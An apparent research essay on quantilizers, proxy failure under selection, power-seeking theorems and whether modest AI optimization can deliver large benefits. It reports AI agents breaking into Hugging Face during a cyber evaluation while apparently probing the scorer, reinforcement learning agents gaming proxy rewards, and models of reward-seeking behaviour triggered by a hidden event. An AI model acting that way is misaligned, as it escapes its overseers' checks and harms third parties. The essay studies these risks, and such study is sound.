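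The difference grows if the system also chooses the questions. OpenAI's team assembled the test sets of unsolved problems, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. But Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model did not solve, which would show whether it failed mostly on the important ones.

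Bloom's 68 conjectures avoid this problem because he committed to the list before anyone knew which of them an AI could solve. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that stating the crucial intermediate results in his own work is often much harder than proving them. A person who supplies a well-posed question has already done part of the search.

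Kirgis and colleagues (2026) left more of this to the AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the work and rejected it.

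Such a small experiment can't distinguish a p of one in three from one in a million, and repeating it enough times to find out would be impractical. At $3,000 a run, a thousand runs would cost $3 million, and experts would have to read a thousand reports, many of which might look competent. Ten bits of selection, or picking the best of about a thousand, is easy when a computer can check the answers but nearly infeasible when an expert has to think about each one.

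### Whose ideas they were

The probability of a discovery also depends on the information the system already had. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Suppose Claude would propose the right mechanism once in a million tries if it knew only the published literature, and once in four tries if it also had the group's notes. The notes would then have supplied about 18 of the 20 bits needed. Claude's contribution might still be useful, but the discovery would be poor evidence that a model can reach such results with a small amount of search. Judging how much the notes contributed would require seeing them and the prompts.

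Similar disputes have followed the mathematical results. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. A proof checker can't settle these disputes because it confirms that a proof is correct without showing where the ideas came from.

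*Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) describes a case that points in the opposite direction. On September 27, GPT-6 Astra found the first proof of a conjecture that interested Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton. He and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting the proof. Before they posted their paper, OpenAI's October release included a proof of the same conjecture. If the two models proved it independently, finding a proof was probably not very improbable for models of that generation, just as independent discovery by several people suggests that many others could have made the same step.

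### Results without a proof checker

Search in mathematics is unusually safe and uses unusually few resources. OpenAI's model left thousands of problems unsolved, but the failures used only computing time, and a proof that Lean rejects harms nobody. In a laboratory, each wrong idea takes materials and weeks of work, so the same 3.4 bits of optimization would be much more expensive, though still possible for many kinds of experiment.

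A pivotal act, such as stopping every dangerous AI project in the world, is even less like these discoveries. Someone attempting it can't carry out 4,000 plans and keep the one that works, because a single failed attempt would change how rivals and governments behave. They would have to rank the plans before trying any, and no program can tell a plan that would work from one that merely looks convincing.

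## Whether the danger lies in hard selection or in a faulty objective

A quantilizer that must rank untested plans uses a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. The case for limiting selection depends on the proxy leaving something out. If it left nothing out, the top-scoring plan would be the best plan, and picking at random from the top thousandth would only give a worse plan on average. Some people therefore see limited selection as a way to cope with a flawed score, and would rather fix the score. Others think a hard search for powerful plans finds dangerous ones under any score, or almost any.

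### Two accounts of what goes wrong

On the objective account, the danger comes from a faulty score. If the water utility's score covered cost, purity, the coast and everything else its customers care about, the utility could safely search as hard as it liked. Limiting the search to 10 bits would leave the score's faults in place and make the utility miss its best plans.

On the search account, which Yudkowsky defended in his 2021 conversations, the danger lies in the plans themselves. If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, many near the top would begin by acquiring money, computers or influence, because these help with almost any ambitious project. A plan that gathers resources without regard for people is also simpler to specify than one that respects everything people value, so far more of the possible plans are careless. It makes little difference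 whether the program that produces the ranking has goals, because a plan can be dangerous no matter who carries it out.

Yudkowsky applied this to AI systems that would only do research on AI safety. He thinks such systems are dangerous if their work is powerful enough to save the world, however they do it. His example was megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no human could check. One reply is that a harmful plan must be complicated enough to fool the people who carry it out, and the first plans good enough to make a difference may not be that complicated.

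The objective still matters under the search account, because a score that captured human values would rank the hostile plans lower. On this account, capturing those values takes a great deal of information and matters most for hard tasks, since easy ones have plenty of harmless solutions.

Ngo objected that the same argument seems to apply to winning a game of chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, founding a billion-dollar company, or taking over a country. It fails for chess, where programs search very hard and harm nobody. If it holds for taking over a country, its proponents have to explain where between the two it starts to hold. One answer is that tasks become dangerous as they become harder and more entangled with the world, so proving a theorem is safer than founding a company. This ranks the tasks but does not show at what point they become dangerous.

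Another answer is that a chess program is safe because it chooses only among legal moves. A planner free to do anything to beat a grandmaster might drug him. But this also suggests a weakness in the search account, which describes a list of all possible plans, whereas a quantilizer draws from the base distribution γ. Trustworthy people propose some kinds of plan far more often than others, so the danger depends on how many of the workable plans they would propose are hostile.

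### What happens when the proxy improves

The two accounts imply different results when the proxy improves but the amount of selection stays the same. Suppose a quantilizer keeps the top one in a million plans, which is about 20 bits of selection. In the earlier example, p is one in a million, c is one in a billion, and every catastrophic plan also succeeds at the task, so one success in a thousand is a catastrophe.

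| What the proxy can detect | Chance of success | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Plans that work, with as many impostors | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Exactly the plans that work | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Plans that work and do no hidden harm | 999 in 1,000 | 0 |

Improving the proxy from useless to perfect at identifying plans that work makes a catastrophe a million times more likely, even though the number of bits of optimization stays the same. Only the last improvement, in which the proxy also accounts for the harm, makes the system safer.

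People who hold the objective account expect developers to reach or nearly reach the last row by improving the score. People who hold the search account expect proxies to get good at recognizing plans that work long before they can recognize hostile ones, and think that far more than one in a thousand successes are hostile. If nine in ten were hostile, the chance of catastrophe in the third row would be 90 percent.

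The share of hostile plans among successful ones therefore matters more than either side's general principle. Nobody has measured that share for pivotal acts, for the same reason that nobody has measured p. But smaller problems allow direct tests of how selection interacts with the quality of the score.

### Experiments with a known true score

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues. Gao's group built a "real" reward function and a simpler proxy that agreed closely with it on the ordinary outputs of a base model. They then optimized for the proxy and tracked the real reward. Because they had both functions, they could see exactly when the two diverged, which is impossible when the true goal exists only in people's heads.

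They measured the amount of optimization by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs the optimized model produces. For a quantilizer, this equals the bits of optimization, log2(1/q), or less if an option falls at the cutoff. The real reward was a roughly quadratic function of the KL divergence with a negative leading coefficient, so it rose to a peak and then fell, although the proxy had seemed nearly as good as the real reward on ordinary outputs.

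The curve is compatible with both accounts, since a perfect proxy would have produced no peak and stopping at the peak would have avoided the loss. It does show that a proxy's agreement with the true objective on typical outputs is a poor guide to its agreement on selected ones. The reward model that Brown and colleagues used to pick answers to MATH problems had a milder form of this problem, as its choices stopped improving at around a hundred samples.

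Carey's three simulated tasks are a direct test of quantilizers. He gave each agent a proxy that differed from the score he really cared about:

| Task | Proxy | True score | What the optimizer did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right at each moment | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | Average forward lean | Time survived plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
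| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The three optimizers were standard reinforcement learning agents trained to maximize the proxy, and all earned a high proxy score and a low true score. The quantilizers imitated the top half, quarter, tenth or hundredth of a set of recorded human plays, ranked by the proxy, and beat the optimizers on every task.

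The results were much weaker in comparison with simple imitation of all the recordings. Only the Hopper quantilizer that kept the top hundredth, a selection of 6.6 bits, did substantially better than imitation. Hopper quantilizers with larger q hardly improved on it, and the quantilizers for Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse.

Carey had expected the opposite pattern. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the quantilizer has a theoretical guarantee, because the hidden part of the score is never positive. He says the quantilizer succeeded on Hopper because the recordings that ranked highest on forward lean were also better by the true score. The amount of data may matter too, since 1% is about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper recordings but only about 9 of the 901 Mountain Car recordings.

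For moderate selection, these results favor the objective account. The same 6.6 bits helped on one task and did nothing useful on the others, depending on how well the proxy ranked the recorded human behavior. The optimizers' results fit the search account better, because the optimizers went outside that behavior and found a trick each time. But the tasks are small, and falling over is a very different kind of failure from taking over a laboratory.

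METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, described a larger case in August 2026. OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and METR reported that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Errors with heavy tails

How quickly a proxy fails under selection depends on how its errors are distributed, especially the largest ones. Suppose the true quality of the proposals in a large box follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. The proxy reports true quality exactly, except that one proposal in 10,000 contains a flaw that gives it an extremely high score. Flawed proposals are no better or worse than average.

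| Fraction kept (q) | Bits | Share of kept proposals that are flawed | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 1% | 2.6 |
| 1/1,000 | 10.0 | 10% | 3.1 |
| 1/5,000 | 12.3 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 1/10,000 | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |

In this example, ten bits of selection works very well, but three more bits eliminate the entire gain. The proxy is right 99.99 percent of the time, so it would score very well on almost any ordinary test. Making its flaws ten times rarer would allow only 3.3 more bits of selection before the gain disappears.

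*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results of this kind. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and distinguishes heavy-tailed from light-tailed errors. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay, as with the sizes of fortunes. Light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, have almost no extreme values.

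One of their models of optimization keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and raises the threshold without limit. For options drawn from the base distribution γ, this is a quantilizer with q shrinking toward zero. They assume that error and true value are independent. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with the true values, the average true value of the kept outputs falls back to the average under γ. If the errors are light-tailed enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the kept outputs grows without limit.

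The total of an output's true value and error can be very high because either one is very high or because both are fairly high. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, nearly every very high total comes from an extreme error on an output of ordinary quality.

A heavy-tailed proxy threatens a quantilizer's usefulness more than its safety, because Taylor's limit on harm is the same for any objective. But the quantilizer could use all the selection it is allowed without any benefit.

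The other safeguard that Kwa and colleagues studied does worse. Developers who train language models against a learned reward usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base model. The penalty limits an average, so a model can make a very rare output enormously more likely at little cost. Take a base model whose outputs score above t with probability 1/t², and a trained model that raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves like the base model. These high-scoring outputs contribute at least 10 to the average score:

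| Score threshold (t) | Probability under the base model | Probability after training | Times likelier | KL divergence in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 0.0002 |

Further down the table, the penalty falls almost to zero while the largest density ratio grows. By the theorem, when the score is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Such a policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time, so it is hardly more useful. A quantilizer rules out such policies because it caps every density ratio at 1/q.

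The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence are more likely to keep growing under an ordinary penalty, in which case true quality may grow too. They are more pessimistic about designs that hold the divergence constant, because a model that can't move further from the base can still raise its score by making its rare tricks more extreme.

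The researchers also checked whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha, a medium-sized reward model, scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A smaller reward model, tested on random strings of text, gave similar results. Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings were harder to classify but were consistent with a light tail. They then searched for texts with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable under the chatbot that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 19 bits and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

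This is good news for the models tested, but the evidence has limits. The 16,000 texts cover about 14 bits of selection. A flaw that occurs once in 10,000 texts would probably have appeared among them, but one that occurs once in a million had less than a 2 percent chance of appearing. That rarer flaw would ruin a quantilizer that selected by 20 bits. The targeted search for high-scoring texts reaches further, but failing to find a flaw doesn't prove that none exists. Kwa and colleagues add that real errors are probably not independent of true value, and that future reward signals could have heavier tails than those tested.

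### What an imitator cannot rule out

The discussion so far has assumed that the base distribution is sound and only the score is faulty. Cohen and colleagues consider a base distribution that is a prediction of what trustworthy people would do.

A model can predict people almost perfectly and still give a small probability to something they never do, such as disabling an alarm. An agent that copies this model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, so a small divergence from the model does not guarantee a small divergence from the people.

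The main theorem makes this worse for an idealized Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, such as the arrival of a message dated 2030. After that, the twin predicts that the demonstrators will pursue the reward as effectively as possible. The twin's program needs extra code to recognize the event, compute the objective, search for a good plan, and store one number that sets how good the plan must be. If that code takes Δ bits, the twin has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

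Data from before the event cannot separate the two, because they agree about all of it. When the event comes, the imitator must still assign a probability of at least 2^−Δ to reward-seeking behavior that the people it imitates might never show. An agent that waits for the event and then seeks the reward therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits. More training data helps only by including simple events that had not happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that this process is extraordinarily slow, since in principle the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this with the unfamiliar road conditions that self-driving cars keep encountering, however much driving data their developers collect.

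How much this matters for a quantilizer depends on the size of Δ. If the extra code takes 200 bytes, Δ is 1,600 bits, and the guaranteed probability of the bad behavior is far too small for a quantilizer with a 23-bit budget to reach. It matters more for an agent that runs for a long time under a penalty on each step. At 0.01 bits per word fragment, an agent that writes a million fragments can diverge by 10,000 bits, well over the 1,600 needed.

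But 2^−Δ is only a minimum, and real language models don't weigh programs by their length. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained an agent by reinforcement learning on top of Mixtral, an open language model. They report that Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviors in new situations, and that the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

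The theorem assumes a faulty objective, so that getting close to the maximum reward is dangerous. With a perfect objective, it would be harmless for the base distribution to give some probability to everything it can't rule out. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base distribution instead of the objective. Their imitator asks a human for help when it is uncertain, so it doesn't have to give probability to everything it can't rule out. An agent held close to this imitator would avoid anything the people it imitates might *not* do, whereas an ordinary imitator permits anything they might do. The exact version would take too much computation to run, and the researchers lacked the tools to test it.

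### Whether quantilizers seek power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) provides the most direct mathematical support for the search account. Its results cover agents that maximize, agents that accept anything good enough, agents that choose the best of a few random options, and quantilizers.

A simplified version of Pac-Man illustrates the idea. The character can die at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them, and the best outcome requires survival in the other four. Most of these objectives therefore favor staying alive, even though none of them assigns a value to survival itself. More generally, when one group of outcomes contains several copies of another, most rearrangements of an objective favor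 the larger group. Power gives an agent access to more outcomes, so most rearrangements favor having it.

For quantilizers, however, the theorem assumes that the base distribution γ is uniform, with every option equally likely. The proof swaps the values of two outcomes, and the agent's choices swap with them. If γ is human-like, the outcomes also have different base probabilities, and swapping the values does not swap those probabilities.

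An AI adviser can leave decisions with the utility's managers or take control in one of two ways. If all three outcomes are equally likely, a quantilizer with q = 1/3 takes control under four of the six possible rankings of the outcomes, as in the game. If human advisers instead leave decisions with the managers 98 percent of the time and take control in each of the two ways 1 percent of the time, a quantilizer with q = 1/10 leaves the managers in charge at least 80 percent of the time under every ranking, including those that put this outcome last.

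The 1/q limit implies that no objective can make the quantilizer seize power more often than not if the base distribution gives seizing power a probability of less than q/2. So the tendency does not hold for a human-like γ as long as q is large enough relative to how often people seize power.

The tendency to seek power comes back when selection is hard enough. With q = 1/100, the adviser again takes control under four of the six orders. If people would seize power in one draw in a million, the tendency can return in full at around 20 bits of selection, which is roughly what the critics say the most ambitious tasks need. People also routinely seek modest amounts of money and influence, so a quantilizer imitating them would do so too, at any q.

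The theorem also counts rearrangements of an objective, most of which no designer would choose. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build power-seeking AI systems, and would not be worrying for a system aligned with human interests. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems bear on the likelihood that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. For quantilizers, the theorem shows what happens when the base distribution γ carries no information about what people do, but the purpose of γ is to supply that information.

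### Letting the proxy's reliability set the selection

If both the score and the search contribute to the danger, the amount of selection could depend on how good the score is. Jeremy Gillen develops this idea in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*. He responds to an earlier criticism that nobody had explained where a quantilizer's base distribution and threshold should come from. He proposes using an imitator of humans as the base distribution and setting the threshold by measuring how reliable the score is.

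In his version, the agent has a probability distribution over possible value functions instead of a single score. Developers test this distribution on held-out examples to get an upper limit on its average error for ordinary plans drawn from γ. By the same reasoning as in Taylor's theorem, the average error on selected plans is at most 1/q times as large (after adding a constant so that the error is never negative). The agent then chooses the distribution of plans with the best worst case across all value functions compatible with that limit. The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also leaves out the very highest-ranked plans, whose estimates are too uncertain.

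A simpler version shows how selection grows with reliability. Suppose proxy scores under γ follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and the average gap between proxy and true value is at most k. After selection, the gap is at most k/q, so the guaranteed true value is the average proxy score of the kept plans minus k/q. For each k, one value of q makes this guarantee as high as possible:

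| Average error on ordinary plans (k) | Best fraction to keep | Bits | Guaranteed average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 38 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | about 1 in 300 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.0001 | about 1 in 2,600 | 11.3 | 3.4 |

Each tenfold improvement in the proxy justifies about three more bits of selection. A quantilizer with a fixed limit of, say, eight bits would select too hard for the first proxy and too mildly for the third. Gillen expects his approach to keep the damage from proxy errors roughly constant as proxies improve.

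This mostly supports the objective account, since better scores permit harder selection, but selection stays limited as long as the scores have errors. Showing that errors are rare enough for hard selection also takes many checks. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and developers check n plans drawn from γ and find no errors. By the 3/n rule, serious errors probably occur in fewer than 3 plans in n, so the average error is below about 3/n. The bound on average error after selection stays below 1 only if q is larger than 3/n. Three thousand checked plans therefore support at most 10 bits of selection, and three million support at most 20. The checks must also measure the plans' true value correctly.

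In the earlier example, a flaw in one proposal in 10,000 adds little average error if its effect on the score is limited, but can add a huge amount if it isn't. Limiting the possible score is therefore an easy way to protect against this, and Kwa and colleagues likewise recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward. A flawed plan can still tie with the best ones, but a single absurd score can't dominate the average.

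Gillen also addresses the old worry that a quantilizer might build a maximizer. He would penalize plans that gain much more power than the designers expect, which adds part of the missing objective by hand. On the search account, safety would depend heavily on this penalty, because a plan strong enough to matter would tend to gain power.

Gillen hopes for an assistant that could help solve the alignment problem while remaining safely limited, and expects people to use the first such systems to find a more permanent solution. It is unclear whether research of that quality is possible with 10 or 20 bits of optimization. Gillen concedes that developers will be tempted to bypass the limit. One reader of his proposal explained that each small increase in optimization does little additional damage, so developers may discover the dangerous threshold only after crossing it.

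## Large benefits from modest AI without a single decisive task

A developer whose systems never select by more than a few bits will probably stay far below any such threshold. How much that developer can achieve depends on how benefits add up. Electricity transformed the economy through many lamps and motors, none of them decisive alone. Several writers expect AI to work the same way, by doing a very large number of useful tasks that people could often have done themselves. In that case, a tiny success probability p for any one transformative draw would matter little, because nobody would need that draw.

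### A million small selections

Suppose a company's programmers use an AI tool a million times a year for tasks such as fixing a bug or writing a test. One draft in eight from the base distribution γ is good enough to use, and each usable draft saves an hour. Without selection, the company saves 125,000 hours. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 applies 3 bits of selection. If its objective ranks usable drafts above the rest, it always returns a usable one and saves a million hours, which is a year's work for about 500 people. Returning the best of eight samples saves about 656,000 hours, because all eight drafts are unusable about a third of the time.

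No single output is surprising, since each is at most eight times as likely as it was under γ and any competent programmer might have written it. The chance that a million unselected drafts would all be usable is one in 2^3,000,000, but as with the twenty-step chain, the improbability of the whole is a poor guide to its difficulty.

The gain also doesn't depend on any particular draft. If 1 percent of the drafts are useless, the company loses 1 percent of the benefit, whereas a plan to stop every dangerous AI project may be worth nothing if 1 percent of it fails.

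### The harm adds up too

Taylor's theorem applies to each use separately, and the expected harm adds across uses. Suppose one draft in 10,000 under γ has a hidden fault that costs $5,000, an average of 50 cents per draft. A million unselected drafts would then do about $500,000 of damage. With 3 bits of selection, the expected damage is at most $4 million, or $4 for each hour saved. The company would reach that limit only if the objective strongly favored faulty drafts. Ten times as many uses would multiply both the benefit and the damage by ten, so scale alone can't make the damage exceed the benefit.

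Catastrophes are different, because one may be enough to end the whole enterprise. The risks of separate uses add up, as they did for the assistant that made one decision a day, so n selected drafts have a total risk of at most n × c/q:

| Number of uses | Bits per use | Limit on the probability of catastrophe | Largest c for a 1% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23 | 8.4 million × c | 1 in 840 million |
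| 1 million | 0 | 1 million × c | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 3 | 8 million × c | 1 in 800 million |
| 1 billion | 3 | 8 billion × c | 1 in 800 billion |

A million uses at 3 bits need almost exactly as safe a base distribution as a single choice at 23 bits. But programmers who did the million tasks by hand would also run a risk of a million times c, so mild selection makes an existing risk at most eight times as large, whereas a single 23-bit choice can make the risk of one human action 8.4 million times as large. This comparison is less reassuring when cheap AI leads people to do a billion tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

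Many choices that are harmless one by one can do harm together, as with the trader's daily sales. Suppose programmers build a free software library into 5 percent of their drafts, and the automated tests slightly favor it. With q = 1/8, the library could end up in as many as 40 percent of a million chosen drafts. Each program might be good, but a hidden flaw in the library would now affect 400,000 programs instead of 50,000. Individual programmers have different habits, so their mistakes tend to be scattered, whereas a million uses of one objective can all favor the same choice. Counting how many programs use each library would reveal the problem, but inspecting the programs one at a time would not.

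### Services instead of an all-purpose agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. A service, as LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines it, delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A translator might need superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task begins with one text and ends with another. Translating well gives it no reason to make plans about the world.

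In Drexler's account, developing new services is itself a set of services, such as interpreting requests, suggesting designs, testing systems and monitoring them once people use them. AI can speed up these tasks one by one, including those in AI research, without any system that rewrites itself. He concludes that open-ended agents would add nothing of unique and substantial value. Keeping development separate from use also keeps the finished product fixed, so developers can test it extensively before people use it.

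Taylor's quantilizer limits how hard a system searches, while Drexler limits the task and lets the system search hard within it, much as a chess program searches hard among legal moves. He argues that strong optimization for a bounded task can even be a constraint, because the system wastes no resources on anything else. Limiting the task works best when its boundaries are clear, as they are for "translate this letter" but hardly are for "make the company profitable."

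Since 2019, developers have built single language models that can translate, program and give advice, as well as agents based on these models that work unsupervised for hours. Companies evidently see value in such agents, which counts against Drexler's forecast about incentives but doesn't refute his claim that bounded services could do most of the same work.

Ngo reached a similar position from the history of AI. In notes written after his September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, he pointed out that chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding had all required far less general systems than people had expected. He predicted that this would continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

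Ngo distinguished between training a system to predict text and video, rewarding it on bounded tasks, and rewarding it for long-term goals in a rich environment. Most of his probability of catastrophe came from the last kind of training. Feedback on long-term goals in the real world is slow, so he expected systems trained on bounded tasks to change the world first. Yudkowsky replied, much as he had about the ABC conjecture, that an AI might well prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but that a pivotal act would require solving a different order of problem, such as designing nanomachinery.

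Ngo's forecast about mathematics and programming has held up well. But general language models produced most of the recent mathematical results, so developers can no longer assume a capable system will be narrow. They have to set the boundaries of the task themselves.

### Why no single act may have to be pivotal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied directly to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for despair in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts much of the list. He thinks that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that no physically implemented reward would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as possible. But he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that no single contribution has to be decisive, because aligned systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research,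 demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the "free energy", meaning the unexploited opportunities that a hostile AI could use to grow explosively.

Christiano also argues that before any AI can easily build nanotechnology and overpower everyone, as in Yudkowsky's stories, slightly weaker systems will already have transformed human research or killed people in more ordinary ways. He expects early transformative systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback, and people to combine the resulting abilities in large projects that initially involve many human workers. On this account, even nanotechnology would come from a long series of choices that each need only modest optimization.

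How safe such a series is depends on whether people can check the pieces. Yudkowsky doubts they can, while Christiano thinks that in almost every field of research and development, verifying a result is much easier than producing it. Software companies offer some evidence, because AI has recently made software much easier to produce.

### Eight hundred developers and a target

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the company covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

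The developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters had already been unusually productive, so simply comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using an AI tool, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use didn't change. The comparison included 451 developers who adopted the tools and 113 who never did.

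A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, then kept growing with use. After controlling strictly for the calendar month, He and colleagues estimate a gain of about 50 percent at the levels of use they observed, and a doubling only after roughly nine months. The company approached its target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The additional changes were larger and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so the developers weren't simply cutting their work into smaller pieces.

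The gains were similar at every level of seniority, but they were concentrated in newer projects and barely present in old ones, where a change has to fit code that other people wrote years ago. He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use. Results in earlier studies ranged from a 19 percent slowdown among experienced open-source developers to a 56 percent speedup on isolated tasks.

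The results complicate Christiano's claim about verification. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Checking a change may still be easier than writing it, but AI made writing so much easier that checking became the limiting step. If the developers had generated eight drafts of every change and asked colleagues to pick the best, the reviewers would have had up to eight times as much to read. In practice, tests and other programs will have to do most of the selecting, so the quality of those proxies limits even the 3 bits of selection that come from picking the best of eight.

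Developers reversed or repaired merged changes no more often than before, so quality did not visibly suffer. This is good evidence about common faults but almost none about catastrophes. Even if none of the 196,212 changes ever causes a catastrophe, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on c no tighter than about one in 65,000 per change. Keeping the total risk within 1 percent over a million uses at 3 bits requires a c about 12,000 times smaller.

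### Why the gains arrive slowly

Writing more code doesn't necessarily give people more software. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported on research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

Suppose coding is 36 percent of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. A release then takes 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77 percent of the original time, so releases rise by 30 percent. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56 percent. The other 64 percent of the work might include deciding what to build, testing it with customers and persuading people to use it. Downloads also depend on users' attention, which AI coding tools don't increase.

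In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of delay central to their view of AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label allows for enormous change. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They use "AI is normal technology" to describe present systems, to predict the foreseeable future, and to recommend how to treat AI.

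In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a new method from the products companies build with it, their adoption by early users, and everyone else's slower adaptation. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. In a 2025 essay on AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. This conflicts with the idea behind the pivotal act, that everything depends on what the first developers do soon after crossing such a threshold.

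They have kept extending the argument. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, addresses common misunderstandings of the essay, announces a book planned for 2027, and compares the essay with *AI 2027*, which forecasts much faster progress. In June 2026 they wrote that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not.

Adoption figures so far are consistent with a gradual process. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed Census Bureau surveys in which the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. However, the surveys count a firm that uses AI to draft an occasional letter the same as one whose programmers use it for nearly everything. The evidence also comes from a period when AI mostly assisted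 people, and adoption might be faster if a system could take over a whole job without the firm reorganizing around it.

### When small improvements feed on themselves

Small contributions could add up fastest in AI research, since better AI can help researchers build the next version. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this feedback would make progress keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power.

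Their basic model has two feedback loops. Existing algorithms affect how hard it is to find better ones, and they also make AI systems more capable, which helps researchers find improvements. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the strength of that loop, and progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1:

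effect of algorithms on new discoveries + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on new discoveries) > 1

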